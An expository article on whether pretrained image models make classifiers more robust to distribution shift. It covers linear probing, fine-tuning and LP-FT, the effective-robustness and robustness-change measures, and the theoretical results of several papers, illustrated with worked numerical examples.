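# Transfer Learning from Large Pretrained Models as a Source of Robustness

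## Pretrained models, the ways of reusing them, and how robustness is measured

Transfer learning means building a model for one task from a model already trained on another. In image classification, the starting point is usually a pretrained model, also called a core or foundation model. This is a neural network trained on a large general dataset, such as a million labelled photographs or two billion captioned pictures from the web, that others reuse for narrower tasks. Reusing a model takes fewer labels and less computing time than training one from scratch. Many researchers hope it also improves robustness, meaning that the classifier stays accurate when the images it is used on differ from those in its training set.

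Ecologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) took a ResNet-50, a standard image network, that had been pretrained on the ImageNet photograph collection and trained it further on 129,809 pictures from 243 camera traps. On 8,154 new pictures taken by the same cameras on other days, the classifier scored 47.0 out of 100 on macro F1, a measure that counts every species equally. On 42,791 pictures from 48 other cameras, it scored 31.0. Every species in the second set also occurred in the training data, but the backgrounds, lighting, camera angles and mix of animals were different. Pretraining did not prevent the drop, though this result alone doesn't show whether a network trained from scratch would have dropped further.

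Much larger pretrained models still have this problem. *WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) reports results for CLIP, OpenAI's model trained on 400 million captioned images, after adaptation to African camera-trap pictures. Its accuracy was 84.77% on African pictures and 16.17% on American ones. This test is harsher than a change of camera because the continent and some of the species also change.

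### Backbone, head and features

An image classifier of this kind has two parts. The backbone turns an image into a list of numbers, its features. The head is the last layer, which turns the features into one score per class, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, write the features of an image x as g_B(x), where B is the backbone's weights. A linear head with weights v then computes the score v · g_B(x), a weighted sum of the features. Nearly all of the model's weights are in the backbone. A ResNet-50 backbone has about 23 million weights and produces 2,048 features per image, so a linear head for 182 classes adds about 370,000 more.

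A pretrained model comes with a head for its old classes, which the new task doesn't need. The engineer replaces that head with a new one, normally with random weights, and then decides how much of the model to train.

Feature extraction trains only the new head and keeps the backbone frozen at its pretrained weights. When the head is linear, the procedure is called linear probing. Feature extraction needs relatively few labelled images from the task because there are few weights to set. It also takes little compute, since the computer can run each image through the backbone once, store the features, and fit the head as an ordinary logistic regression. However, the features cannot adapt to the task. If the backbone gives two species of antelope nearly the same features, a linear head has little to separate them by.

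Fine-tuning continues training every weight, including those in the backbone, on the task's labelled images. It takes more computation than linear probing, and a large network can easily overfit when there are few images. Kumar and colleagues point out that fine-tuning and training from scratch minimise the same loss on the same data and differ only in their starting weights. Any robustness gained from pretraining must therefore persist in the solution that fine-tuning reaches from the pretrained weights. The same group studied LP-FT, which first finds a good head by linear probing and then fine-tunes the whole model from there. Linear probing takes little computation, so LP-FT needs about as much as plain fine-tuning.

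Some methods fall between freezing the backbone and training all of it. *Fine-Tuning without Distortion*, a workshop abstract, recommends training only selected parts, such as the embedding layers at the input or a short learned prefix. The adapter in the CLIP experiment above is another such method. It is a small set of extra layers, trained while the large model stays fixed.

Image-text models such as CLIP can also be used without any training on the task. CLIP has a second network that turns text into features comparable with those of images. In zero-shot classification, the user writes each class name in a phrase such as "a photo of an ocelot", converts each phrase into features, and assigns each image to the class whose text features are most similar to the image's features. The text features serve as the head, and fine-tuning can also start from a head built this way.

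### Where the backbone comes from

The oldest method is supervised pretraining, in which people label the images and the network learns to predict the labels. Self-supervised pretraining replaces the labels with a target made from the data themselves. In the common contrastive version, the program takes two random crops from each photograph, alters their colours, and trains the backbone to give the two crops similar features while keeping the features of different photographs apart. This training needs a great many images but no annotators. Kumar and colleagues cite a case in which pretraining a ResNet-50 on ImageNet's pictures without their labels raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, from 94% to 98%. That gain was on new data of the same kind, so it is not evidence about robustness. Image-text training falls between the two methods, because people wrote the captions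 but did not write them as class labels.

Multi-task training trains one backbone on several objectives at once. Each objective has its own head, and training minimises a weighted sum of their losses, so the shared features must be useful for all of them. A wildlife model might predict the species, the number of animals and whether the picture is empty. Every objective needs a target, though a self-supervised one needs no human labels. The weights also have to be chosen, and poor weights can let one objective dominate training.

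Self-supervised pretraining produces a backbone, feature extraction and fine-tuning adapt one, and multi-task training can happen at either stage. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether self-supervision is more robust than fine-tuning, since real systems use them in sequence. Kumar and colleagues, for example, applied both linear probing and fine-tuning to backbones from CLIP and from MoCo-v2, a self-supervised method. An experiment that changes the pretraining and the adaptation together cannot show which of the two made the difference.

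Reuse of this kind became routine in computer vision soon after 2012, when a deep network won the annual ImageNet recognition contest by a wide margin. Researchers found that features from such networks, fed into a simple linear classifier, beat hand-designed features on many other tasks, and that fine-tuning often did better still. *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes how ImageNet pretraining became the standard source of features for detecting objects, segmentation (marking which pixels belong to which thing) and recognising actions in video. Huh and colleagues had earlier investigated which properties of ImageNet made its features reusable, but like most of that early work, theirs looked at accuracy. Ramanujan and colleagues asked several of the same questions about robustness.

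### What shifts, and what counts as in or out of distribution

A distribution shift is a difference between the task data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on new examples from the task's training distribution, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on examples from a shifted one. The training distribution is that of the task data, not the pretraining data, so a sketch of a dog is out of distribution for a classifier fine-tuned on photographs even if the backbone's pretraining data included thousands of sketches. Much of the case for pretraining depends on the possibility that the pretraining data includes the kinds of examples that the task data lacks.

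*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) divides distribution shifts by whether the training distribution could have produced the new data. Suppose a cat-and-dog classifier is trained on pictures in which 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, then used where those proportions are reversed. This is an in-support shift, because every new picture could have appeared in training and only the frequencies have changed. The classifier can still fail if it learned a misleading shortcut from its training data. If it relied on the background alone, its accuracy would fall from 90% to 10%. Now suppose all the training pictures were taken by day and the classifier has to work at night. This is an out-of-support shift, because the training distribution would never produce a night picture, however many samples were drawn.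 Here the classifier fails because its training data contained no information about how cats and dogs look in the dark.

The two kinds of shift are harder to separate in practice than in these examples. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call a shift in-support if the new inputs could "reasonably" have come from the training distribution, and they note that purely in-support shifts are hard to find in nature. To sort real test images, they trained a separate classifier to distinguish ordinary ImageNet images from shifted ones, and put the images it classified as ordinary in the in-support group. A new camera trap combines both kinds of shift, because the background is new and familiar animals appear in new proportions. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) tested cameras within one region, with the same species and a similar overall mix of classes, and the error rate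 still rose from 19.06% at known cameras to 41.04% at new ones. The change of surroundings is therefore the likelier cause of the errors, at least in that study.

Koh and colleagues describe two ways to measure ID accuracy. The usual method is to hold back some data from the training distribution and compare the score on those with the score on the shifted data. If the shifted data are inherently harder, the gap overstates the effect of the shift. For example, heads of wheat are harder to count in densely sown fields, wherever the model was trained. The cleaner method is to keep the test set fixed and add some data like it to the training set. On tissue slides from an unfamiliar hospital, moving one of that hospital's ten slides into the training data raised accuracy on the other nine from 71.0% to 82.9%, so the slides' inherent difficulty did not fully explain the lower score. For the camera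 traps, Koh and colleagues used the usual method because they had assigned cameras to the training and test sets at random and so expected the two to be about equally hard.

The camera-trap scores also depend on the choice of metric. About 34% of the pictures are empty, so a useless classifier that always outputs "empty" would have an accuracy of about 34%. Macro F1 penalizes this. For each class, precision is the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct, and recall is the share of that class's pictures that the model finds. The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is high only if both are high. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores over all classes, so rare species count as much as common ones. On a scale of 0 to 100, the always-empty classifier gets an F1 of about 51 on the empty class and 0 on the other 181, for a macro F1 of roughly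 0.3.

In the opening example, macro F1 fell by 16 points between known and new cameras, but plain accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%. Most of the loss was in classes with few pictures. The two macro F1 scores are not strictly comparable, because each averages over the classes present in its test set, and the two sets contain slightly different classes. Koh and colleagues still expected the gap to remain in a stricter comparison because it was so large.

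### The standard test sets

Most of the evidence on robustness comes from a handful of datasets. The usual version of ImageNet has 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes, and researchers have built several shifted test sets around it. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) measured the accuracy of several pretrained models on all of these test sets in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*. The table below shows two of those models. Both are ViT-B/16 vision transformers, but the first was trained only on ImageNet, while the second was pretrained on LAION-2B, a set of two billion captioned web images, and then fine-tuned on ImageNet.

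| Test set | What it contains | ImageNet only (%) | LAION-2B, then ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | The original validation photographs | 79.2 | 85.5 |
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, collected by retracing the original procedure | 66.4 | 75.6 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white drawings, 50 for each of the 1,000 classes | 28.0 | 55.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 paintings, sculptures, toys, origami and other renditions of 200 classes | 38.0 | 68.8 |
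| ImageNet-A | 7,500 photographs in 200 classes, chosen because a ResNet-50 got them wrong | 15.0 | 41.5 |
| ObjectNet | Objects in unusual poses, settings and viewpoints; 113 of its 313 classes overlap with ImageNet's | 33.0 | 51.1 |

The rows are not strictly comparable because three of the sets cover only some of the classes. The images in ImageNet-A were chosen because one particular network misclassified them, so a low score on that set partly reflects how much a model resembles that network.

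Two further datasets, both from the WILDS collection, are closer to practical use. iWildCam-WILDS is the camera-trap set of the opening example. It has 182 classes (181 kinds of animal and "empty"), and its test images come from cameras that are not in the training data. In FMoW-WILDS, the classifier sorts satellite images into 62 types of building or land use. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 onwards, and the score is the model's lowest accuracy across five world regions. Koh and colleagues measured a score of 32.3% under this shift, compared with 48.6% when the training data included recent images.

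### Two measures of robustness

The second model in the table is more accurate than the first on every shifted set, but it may not be more robust, because it is also 6 points better on ordinary ImageNet and a better classifier tends to do better everywhere. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with two invented models. One scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, and the other scores 90% and 76%. The second has higher OOD accuracy, but it loses 14 points under the shift, while the first loses 5.

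Their remedy is to compare each model with what its ID accuracy would lead one to expect. On many shifts, ordinary models fall close to a single line when one plots OOD against ID accuracy. Call the OOD accuracy that this trend predicts b(ID accuracy). Then

**effective robustness = OOD accuracy − b(ID accuracy).**

A model on the trend has an effective robustness of zero, however accurate it is, and a positive value means that it does better under the shift than its ordinary accuracy explains. The trend is usually straight only after a change of scale. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, use the probit scale, which replaces each accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. On this scale, going from 50% to 84% is as big a step as going from 84% to about 98%. The trend is then b(x) = Φ(m × Φ⁻¹(x) + c), where Φ(z)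 is the area to the left of z and the slope m and offset c are fitted to the baseline models. Effective robustness therefore depends on which baseline models are used, and it is not meaningful where the models follow no trend.

The other measure compares a model with its own earlier self:

**robustness change = OOD accuracy after adaptation − OOD accuracy before it.**

Taori and colleagues define this difference for any intervention on a model and call it "relative robustness". Hwang and colleagues fine-tune a model on one ImageNet variant and average the change in accuracy over the others. Neither calculation requires a trend, but the model must be able to do the task before adaptation. CLIP can do it when given the class names, and so can a network that already has an ImageNet head. A backbone without a head has no accuracy to measure before it is trained to classify 181 kinds of animal.

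The two can easily conflict. The table shows the results of two hypothetical ways of adapting a model that starts with 80% ID and 66% OOD accuracy. This model lies exactly on a simplified trend, b = 1.2 × ID accuracy − 30, on the ordinary percentage scale.

| | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Trend predicts | Effective robustness | Robustness change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 80 | 66 | 66 | 0 | – |
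| Adaptation A | 70 | 60 | 54 | +6 | −6 |
| Adaptation B | 90 | 74 | 78 | −4 | +8 |

Adaptation A gains on effective robustness and loses on robustness change, because it lowered accuracy on both kinds of data but lowered it less on the shifted data than the trend predicts. Adaptation B loses on effective robustness and gains on robustness change. B is the better choice for deployment on shifted data, where it gets 74% right against A's 60%. Effective robustness is useful to researchers because it shows whether a method adds anything beyond what a rise in ordinary accuracy would have brought. Taori and colleagues would call an intervention useful only if it scores above zero on both measures.

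Case A occurs in practice. Taori and colleagues took networks trained to withstand tiny deliberate changes to their input and tested them on sets of nearly identical video frames, scoring each set by the network's worst frame. The networks' effective robustness averaged +6.7 points on one such benchmark, but the ResNet-50 networks among them had OOD accuracy an average of 8.5 points lower than the same network without the special training.

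The two measures can also disagree for pretrained models. When Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned the ImageNet-only model of the earlier table on one variant at a time, its average robustness change was +1.3 points. Its average effective robustness, in a slightly different set-up that held back a fifth of the data for validation, was −17.6. Much of that drop comes from differences in the number of classes. Effective robustness here compares a model's accuracy on the other datasets with the accuracy predicted from its score on the fine-tuning set. A model fine-tuned on the 200 classes of ImageNet-R, for example, is then tested on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet-Sketch, but the baseline predicts its accuracy from models that were trained on every class, so the prediction is too high.

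## What theory predicts about frozen features and fine-tuning

A theory of how pretraining affects robustness has to explain why the starting weights still matter after training. Two theorems do this for models simple enough to analyse on paper. Cohen-Wang and colleagues proved one for a classifier with a single layer of weights, and Kumar and colleagues proved the other for a linear backbone with a linear head.

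### Starting weights survive only outside the span of the task data

Cohen-Wang and colleagues analyse logistic regression. Each input x is a list of d numbers, each label y is +1 or −1, and a classifier with weights w predicts the sign of w · x. Pretraining affects only the initial weights, w_init. Starting from these, gradient descent lowers the logistic loss, the sum of log(1 + exp(−y w · x)) over the training examples.

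The theorem needs two conditions. The training inputs must all lie in a subspace W with fewer than d dimensions, which means that the task data lack some kind of variation. A set of pictures taken only by day, for instance, lacks whatever distinguishes night from day. The loss must also have a minimum, meaning that some finite weights attain its lowest value. With a suitable learning rate, gradient descent then converges to

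**w = w_ref + (the part of w_init orthogonal to W).**

The first term, w_ref, is the one point inside W where the loss is lowest. It depends only on the task data, not on the starting point. The second term is the part of the starting weights that lies in directions absent from the training inputs, and training does not change it.

The proof uses the fact that the gradient of the loss is a weighted sum of training inputs. Every step therefore moves the weights within W and leaves their orthogonal component unchanged. That component doesn't affect the loss, because its inner product with any training input is zero. Within W the loss is strictly convex, so gradient descent reaches its only minimum from any starting point.

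Suppose that inputs have two coordinates, that the second is zero in every training input, and that the best first weight is 2. A pretrained classifier starts with weights (0.5, 3) and a random one with (−0.1, 0.2). After training, their weights are (2, 3) and (2, 0.2). They agree on every input whose second coordinate is zero. But on the input (−1, 1), the pretrained classifier's score is 1 and the other's is −1.8, so they predict opposite classes.

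This explains why Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect pretraining to help with out-of-support shifts but not in-support ones. When a shift changes only how often familiar inputs occur, the inputs stay inside W, where the task data completely determine the classifier. For example, if most cats in the training set were indoors, w_ref gives weight to the background whatever the starting weights are. The starting weights matter when a shift brings inputs with components outside W, because they determine how the classifier treats those components.

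Pretraining can also make a model less robust. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a finding by Salman and colleagues about a model pretrained on ImageNet, which has a class for tennis balls, and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, which doesn't. The model remained highly sensitive to tennis balls in images, while a model trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch was not. If tennis balls appeared in the deployment images, the pretrained model would be less robust than the one trained from scratch.

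Taken literally, the theorem also implies that pretraining should not raise ID accuracy, because new examples from the training distribution lie in W, at least once there are enough training examples to span it. In real networks, pretraining often does raise ID accuracy, as in the CIFAR-10 case mentioned earlier. A deep network can fit the same training images in many ways that differ on new images from the same distribution, and its starting weights influence which one it finds. Cohen-Wang and colleagues treat the theorem as a source of intuition and test it with effective robustness, which does not count such ID gains.

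The condition that the loss has a minimum is also restrictive, because it excludes any training set that a linear classifier can separate perfectly. On such a set, larger weights can always lower the loss further, so the part of the weights inside W would keep growing. The orthogonal part would stay fixed at its starting value and become small by comparison. Pretraining would therefore gradually lose influence on inputs with components in both. This excluded case may be the more realistic one, since large networks usually fit their training data perfectly.

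### How fine-tuning distorts good features

In logistic regression, training cannot change the pretrained weights in directions outside the span of the task data. This no longer protects predictions in those directions when the model has both a backbone and a head, because training on the task data can change the head, which applies to all inputs.

Kumar and colleagues study the simplest model of this kind. The backbone is a matrix B that turns an input x into k features, Bx, and the head v turns these into a single number, v · Bx. The task is regression with squared error, and the true outputs come from an ideal backbone B* and an ideal head v*, which combine into a vector of true weights w*. The training inputs span a subspace S, while the OOD inputs have components in every direction, including those outside S. They suggest, for example, inputs of 10,000 numbers, 100 features, and an S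 of 5,000 dimensions. The pretrained backbone B₀ is close to B*, up to a rotation that the head can undo. Training is gradient flow, which is gradient descent with vanishingly small steps.

The argument rests on two properties of fine-tuning. The first concerns the gradient of the loss with respect to the backbone,

**2v(XBᵀv − Y)ᵀX,**

where X holds one training input per row and Y holds the targets. If a direction u is orthogonal to every training input, then Xu = 0, and the gradient does nothing to the features Bu. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features of inputs in S and leaves the features of inputs orthogonal to S alone. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. Before fine-tuning, one head could serve both kinds of input. Afterwards, they need different heads, and the model has only one.

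The second property is that the head and backbone are coupled. The matrix vvᵀ − BBᵀ keeps its initial value throughout fine-tuning, so the head cannot grow unless the backbone grows with it.

Now suppose that the head starts at zero or at random values, as it normally does. For the model to be right outside S, where the features are still the pretrained ones, the head has to end up close to v*. By the coupling, though, a head that has moved that far has also changed the features inside S, and v* applied to those changed features gives wrong outputs. If the model fits the training data instead, the head ends up away from v* and the error appears outside S. The model is wrong somewhere in either case, which gives a lower bound on the OOD error:

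**√(OOD error) ≥ √σ × [ (c / √k) × min(φ, φ² / ‖w*‖) / (1 + ‖w*‖)² − ε ].**

The proof drops constant factors, so the formula is a better guide to how the error scales than to its exact size.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| σ | How much the OOD inputs vary in the direction in which they vary least |
| c | A cosine between 0 and 1; it is 0 if some direction that the backbone uses lies wholly inside S, and 1 if they all lie wholly outside |
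| k | The number of features |
| φ | The error of the starting head v₀, from φ² = \|(v₀ · v*)² − (v* · v*)²\| |
| ‖w*‖ | The length of the list of true weights |
| ε | The distance between the pretrained backbone and the ideal one |

An engineer can change φ more easily than the other quantities. It is large when the head is zero or random and falls to 0 when the head is perfect, in which case the bound disappears. Kumar and colleagues would have preferred a bound that grows with ε, but theirs subtracts ε because they could not rule out that the errors of the backbone and those of fine-tuning might cancel. If the features are poor enough, the bound falls below zero and no longer restricts anything, so the minus sign does not mean that poor features make fine-tuning safer.

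The bound holds throughout fine-tuning. If the pretrained features are good and the starting head is not, the theorem therefore implies that early stopping can't achieve a low OOD error, even though it would fix ordinary overfitting.

### A worked example

The effect appears even with two input coordinates and one feature. Let the true weights be (4, 3) and the pretrained backbone be (0.8, 0.6). The backbone is perfect because a head of 5 scales it to the true weights. The only training input is (1, 0), with target 4. The OOD input is (0, 1), with correct output 3.

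Linear probing keeps the backbone frozen and solves v × 0.8 = 4 for the head v, which gives v = 5. On the input (0, 1), it predicts 5 × 0.6 = 3, which is correct.

Fine-tuning starts with the head, v, at zero and trains both the head and the backbone. The training input's second coordinate is zero, so the backbone's second number stays at 0.6. Its first number, b, starts at 0.8. By the coupling rule, v² − b² keeps its starting value, 0² − 0.8² = −0.64. Training ends when the model fits its one example, which means v × b = 4. Combining the two equations gives v⁴ + 0.64v² − 16 = 0, so v² ≈ 3.69, v ≈ 1.92 and b ≈ 2.08. On the input (0, 1), the model predicts 1.92 × 0.6 ≈ 1.15, well short of 3.

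LP-FT begins fine-tuning from the linear-probing solution. The error on the training example is already zero there, so the gradients for the head and backbone are also zero, and fine-tuning changes neither.

| Method | Final head | Final backbone | Output for (1, 0), target 4 | Output for (0, 1), truth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 5 | (0.8, 0.6) | 4 | 3 |
| Fine-tuning from a zero head | 1.92 | (2.08, 0.6) | 4 | 1.15 |
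| LP-FT | 5 | (0.8, 0.6) | 4 | 3 |

Fine-tuning reached 4 with a smaller change to the weights than raising the head to 5 would have required. It raised the head partway and increased the first feature weight to make up the difference. Increasing the second feature weight would not have helped fit the training example, so that weight stayed the same, and the head is now too small for it. A better starting head reduces the resulting error but does not eliminate it. Starting from a head of 3, the same calculation gives a prediction of 1.89.

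The general bound gives a minimum error of about 0.42 here if the missing constant is 1 and the OOD inputs vary equally in both directions. The actual error is 1.85, so the bound is correct but loose.

The result depends heavily on the quality of the backbone, because all the errors in a frozen backbone carry over to the new task. If the backbone were (0.6, 0.8), which gives too much weight to the second coordinate, and the rest stayed the same, linear probing would need a head of 6.67 and would predict 5.33 on the input (0, 1), which is too high by 2.33. Fine-tuning from zero would predict 1.56, which is too low by 1.44 but now closer than linear probing. LP-FT would stay at 5.33, since linear probing again fits the training example perfectly.

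### Linear probing, fine-tuning and LP-FT compared

Kumar and colleagues prove an upper bound on linear probing's OOD error that is proportional to ε, the error of the backbone, and a lower bound on fine-tuning's OOD error that stays above zero as ε shrinks. As the pretrained features approach the ideal ones, the ratio of linear probing's OOD error to fine-tuning's goes to zero. The comparison requires that the useful features lie neither wholly inside nor wholly outside the span of the training data, which is almost certain if that span is a random subspace. For Gaussian inputs, the paper also gives an explicit threshold for ε below which linear probing has lower OOD error than fine-tuning. The threshold shrinks as the number of features grows, so a backbone with more features has to be more accurate for the guarantee to apply.

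In distribution, fine-tuning does better than linear probing. If the backbone is at all imperfect, in general no head on the frozen features can reproduce the true outputs, so linear probing keeps some error. Fine-tuning can adjust the features until the model fits the training examples exactly. Because the model is linear and the examples span S, an exact fit makes it correct on all of S. Kumar and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, fine-tuning has the lower ID error with probability 1. The worked example is too small to show this advantage, because a single feature can always fit a single training example.

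The case for LP-FT follows from the role of φ. Linear probing supplies a head that is already close to right, so fine-tuning should change the head little and, because of the coupling, should change the backbone little too. LP-FT thus aims to match fine-tuning's ID accuracy without the distortion. Kumar and colleagues prove only that, with perfect features, LP-FT has zero OOD error at all times, while fine-tuning from a random head never reaches zero. But linear probing also has zero error in that case, and LP-FT succeeds only because its second stage changes nothing. They describe the result as a "first cut" and could not prove an upper bound for imperfect features, the only case in which the second stage would be useful. The argument for LP-FT on a real backbone therefore rests partly on intuition and has to rely on experiments.

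### How well the assumptions hold

The exact split between features that change and features that stay fixed holds only for a linear backbone. In a deep network, all images pass through the same filters, so a change made for one image alters the features of others. Kumar and colleagues measured how far the features moved in a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Living-17, a set of animal photographs in which the OOD images show different subtypes of the same 17 animal groups. ID features moved by 0.0188 on average and OOD features by 0.0167. ID features moved further, as predicted, but the linear theory allows no movement for inputs orthogonal to the training data, and the OOD features moved almost 90% as far as the ID ones. Across five datasets and two methods, ID features moved further in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was fine-tuning on satellite images.

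The evidence for the head's role is stronger. On Living-17, LP-FT moved the features by 0.0011 on ID images and 0.0009 on OOD images, 17 to 19 times less than plain fine-tuning. This fits the coupling argument, although small movement does not by itself show that the features were worth preserving.

The theory also assumes that one set of features suits both the training data and the shifted data, and that the pretrained features are close to it. This is plausible if the pretraining data covered both. It is less plausible for a backbone pretrained on ordinary photographs and applied to satellite images, and for their satellite dataset Kumar and colleagues used a backbone pretrained on satellite images. When they deliberately used a weaker self-supervised backbone on Living-17, fine-tuning did better than linear probing on the OOD images, as in the second version of the worked example.

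A clear failure of the assumption comes from neural PDE surrogates, networks that approximate the solutions of physical equations. In *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026), adapting only the normalization layers and the head (0.05% of the weights) did worse than training from scratch in three of four comparisons and about equally well in the fourth, with an error of 0.0602 against 0.0605. The pretrained weights were still valuable, since on one target full fine-tuning reached an error of 0.0387, and a frozen backbone with an adapter, which added 5% more parameters, reached 0.0412. The frozen backbone evidently contained useful information that a new head could not extract alone. These figures come from a single draw of the data, so small differences between them mean little.

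The assumption of noise-free targets matters mostly for the ID result. In the linear model, fine-tuning can fit any linear function on the whole span of the training data, while linear probing adjusts only k numbers. If the labels contain errors and examples are few, fitting fewer numbers averages out more of the noise, so linear probing can do better even on ID data. Kornblith and colleagues, cited by Kumar and colleagues, found that linear probing can be better with very few examples, but fine-tuning was better on all 11 of their datasets once there were more than about 30 examples per class.

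Because the linear model has no noise, it also cannot include dataset bias. Any solution that fits the training data is correct throughout their span S, so a shift that stays inside S does not harm fine-tuning. This agrees with the finding that fine-tuning beats linear probing on CIFAR-10.1, which closely imitates CIFAR-10. But a real training set can contain a misleading shortcut, such as indoor backgrounds in cat photos, and a better starting head does not help with that. In experiments with in-support shifts, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that neither LP-FT nor starting with a zero-shot head improved effective robustness over plain fine-tuning. They suggest combining the fine-tuned model with a zero-shot one, which has never been trained on the biased data.

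The squared error also makes LP-FT look simpler than it is. In the worked example, the first stage brings the training error to exactly zero, so the second stage changes nothing. Classifiers normally train on cross-entropy, the multi-class version of the logistic loss. Its gradient never reaches zero because the predicted probabilities never quite reach 0 or 1, so the second stage always moves the backbone to some extent.

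### What later analyses add

Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, studied this more realistic case. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) approximates a network by a straight-line function of its weights near their starting values. Under this approximation, the change in the model's scores for an input x after a short period of fine-tuning is

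**learning rate × Σᵢ [P(x, xᵢ) + F(x, xᵢ)] δᵢ,**

where the sum runs over the training examples xᵢ, and δᵢ is the difference between the true label of xᵢ and the predicted probabilities. P measures how similar the pretrained features of x and xᵢ are, and linear probing uses this term as well. F is the contribution from moving the backbone, which only fine-tuning has.

The head's weights appear twice in F, but only once in the formula for the change in the features. Larger head weights therefore make the scores change more for each unit of change in the features. To raise a score by 1, a feature has to move by 1 if its head weight is 1, but by only 0.2 if the weight is 5.

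This matters because linear probing makes the head large. Cross-entropy keeps falling as correct predictions become more confident, and when only the head can change, it must grow to produce that confidence. Tomihari and Sato found that the head grew much more during linear probing than during fine-tuning on a language task. LP-FT thus preserves features for two reasons. The head is already accurate, so the errors δᵢ are small, and it is also large, so small changes to the features can correct the errors that remain. Kumar and colleagues had identified only the first reason. Their result that features stay fixed outside the training span follows as a special case when the backbone is linear.

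The large head also makes the model overconfident, so its probabilities no longer match how often it is right. Tomihari and Sato correct this with temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one constant without changing the predicted classes. Their analysis is only valid near the starting weights, so it describes the beginning of distortion well but not a backbone that goes on to learn substantially new features.

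Other work asks when a backbone does learn new features during fine-tuning. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, point out that the usual linear model with a single output cannot answer this, because it favours the same solutions whether or not its features change much. They use diagonal linear networks instead. In these, each input coordinate has its own hidden weight and its own output weight, and the product of the two is the coordinate's effective weight. Among all the solutions that fit the task data, training then selects the one with the lowest total penalty. For a small effective weight z on a given coordinate, the penalty is approximately z² / (2s), with

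**s = 2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (β/c)²)) + γ².**

Here β is the effective weight the coordinate had after pretraining. The other three numbers describe how the engineer set up the network: c is the overall size of the weights before pretraining, λ is the relative size of the two layers, and γ is the size of the new head. A coordinate that was important in pretraining has a large s, so it is easy to reuse.

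When c = 0.1, λ = 0 and γ = 0, a coordinate with β = 1 has s ≈ 2.21, and one that pretraining did not use has s = 0.4, so the penalty for using the familiar coordinate is about 5.5 times smaller. With a new head of size γ = 2, the values are 6.21 and 4.4, and the penalty is only 1.4 times smaller. The new head removes most of the preference for pretrained features, even though the backbone starts from the same pretrained information. Anguita and colleagues distinguish four regimes, according to whether fine-tuning depends on the pretrained features and whether it refines them. Smaller starting weights in the early layers allow a network to do both, which is best when the new task needs only some of the old features. The same settings affected accuracy in ResNets on small images and in transformers on modular arithmetic.

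*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) corrects the case for LP-FT more directly for tasks that need a feature the backbone lacks. It studies a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. The true function is a sum of m + 1 such units. Pretraining has learned m of them perfectly, and fine-tuning must learn the last one.

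They conclude that in this setting LP-FT "only delays feature distortion". Linear probing cannot produce the missing unit, so it compensates by giving the old units slightly wrong output weights. In their theoretical set-up, with 20 old units at right angles to one another, each output weight is about 4% too high. Once fine-tuning begins to learn the new unit, these weights have to come down, and the old features shift with them. Kumar and colleagues' proof avoids this problem because it assumes perfect features, so the weights need no readjustment.

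Boursier and Flammarion propose training the head much faster than the backbone throughout, so that the head is always near its best value for the current features. In the limiting case where the head adapts instantly and the spare unit starts very small, they prove that the old features stay fixed while the new one converges to the correct direction. The number of examples needed is proportional to the number of input dimensions d and does not depend on m, whereas learning all the units from scratch would take at least on the order of m × d. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs, true units at right angles, and d at least on the order of m².

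They also compared the methods in a simulation with 20 known units, 500 input dimensions and 4,000 examples. LP-FT did well for the first few epochs and then deteriorated, ending with about as much distortion as plain fine-tuning. Training at two speeds caused almost no distortion. L2-SP, which penalizes moving the hidden weights away from their pretrained values, also kept distortion low. Both methods reached a much lower test error than LP-FT but needed many more epochs. Linear probing caused no distortion, but its error could not fall below a certain level because it could not learn the new unit.

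The simulation measured test error on new data from the training distribution, and it measured distortion by how well the features still served the pretraining task. It therefore shows that LP-FT can lose pretrained features, but not that losing them makes a classifier fail under a shift. The ranking was also reversed on real images from Living-17, where Kumar and colleagues found that LP-FT outperformed both a tenfold higher learning rate for the head and an L2-SP penalty. A tenfold difference in learning rate is far from the limit that the later theorem describes, and the backbone may already have had most of the features that the task needed.

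## Surveys of many trained models

The theorems in the last section cover models far simpler than the networks people use, so several groups have tested hundreds or thousands of trained classifiers. They plot each classifier as a point, with its accuracy on ordinary (ID) test data on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on shifted (OOD) test data on the vertical axis, usually on the probit scale. They then fit a line through the models trained from scratch on the task data. A pretrained model above this line has positive effective robustness.

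### The linear trend

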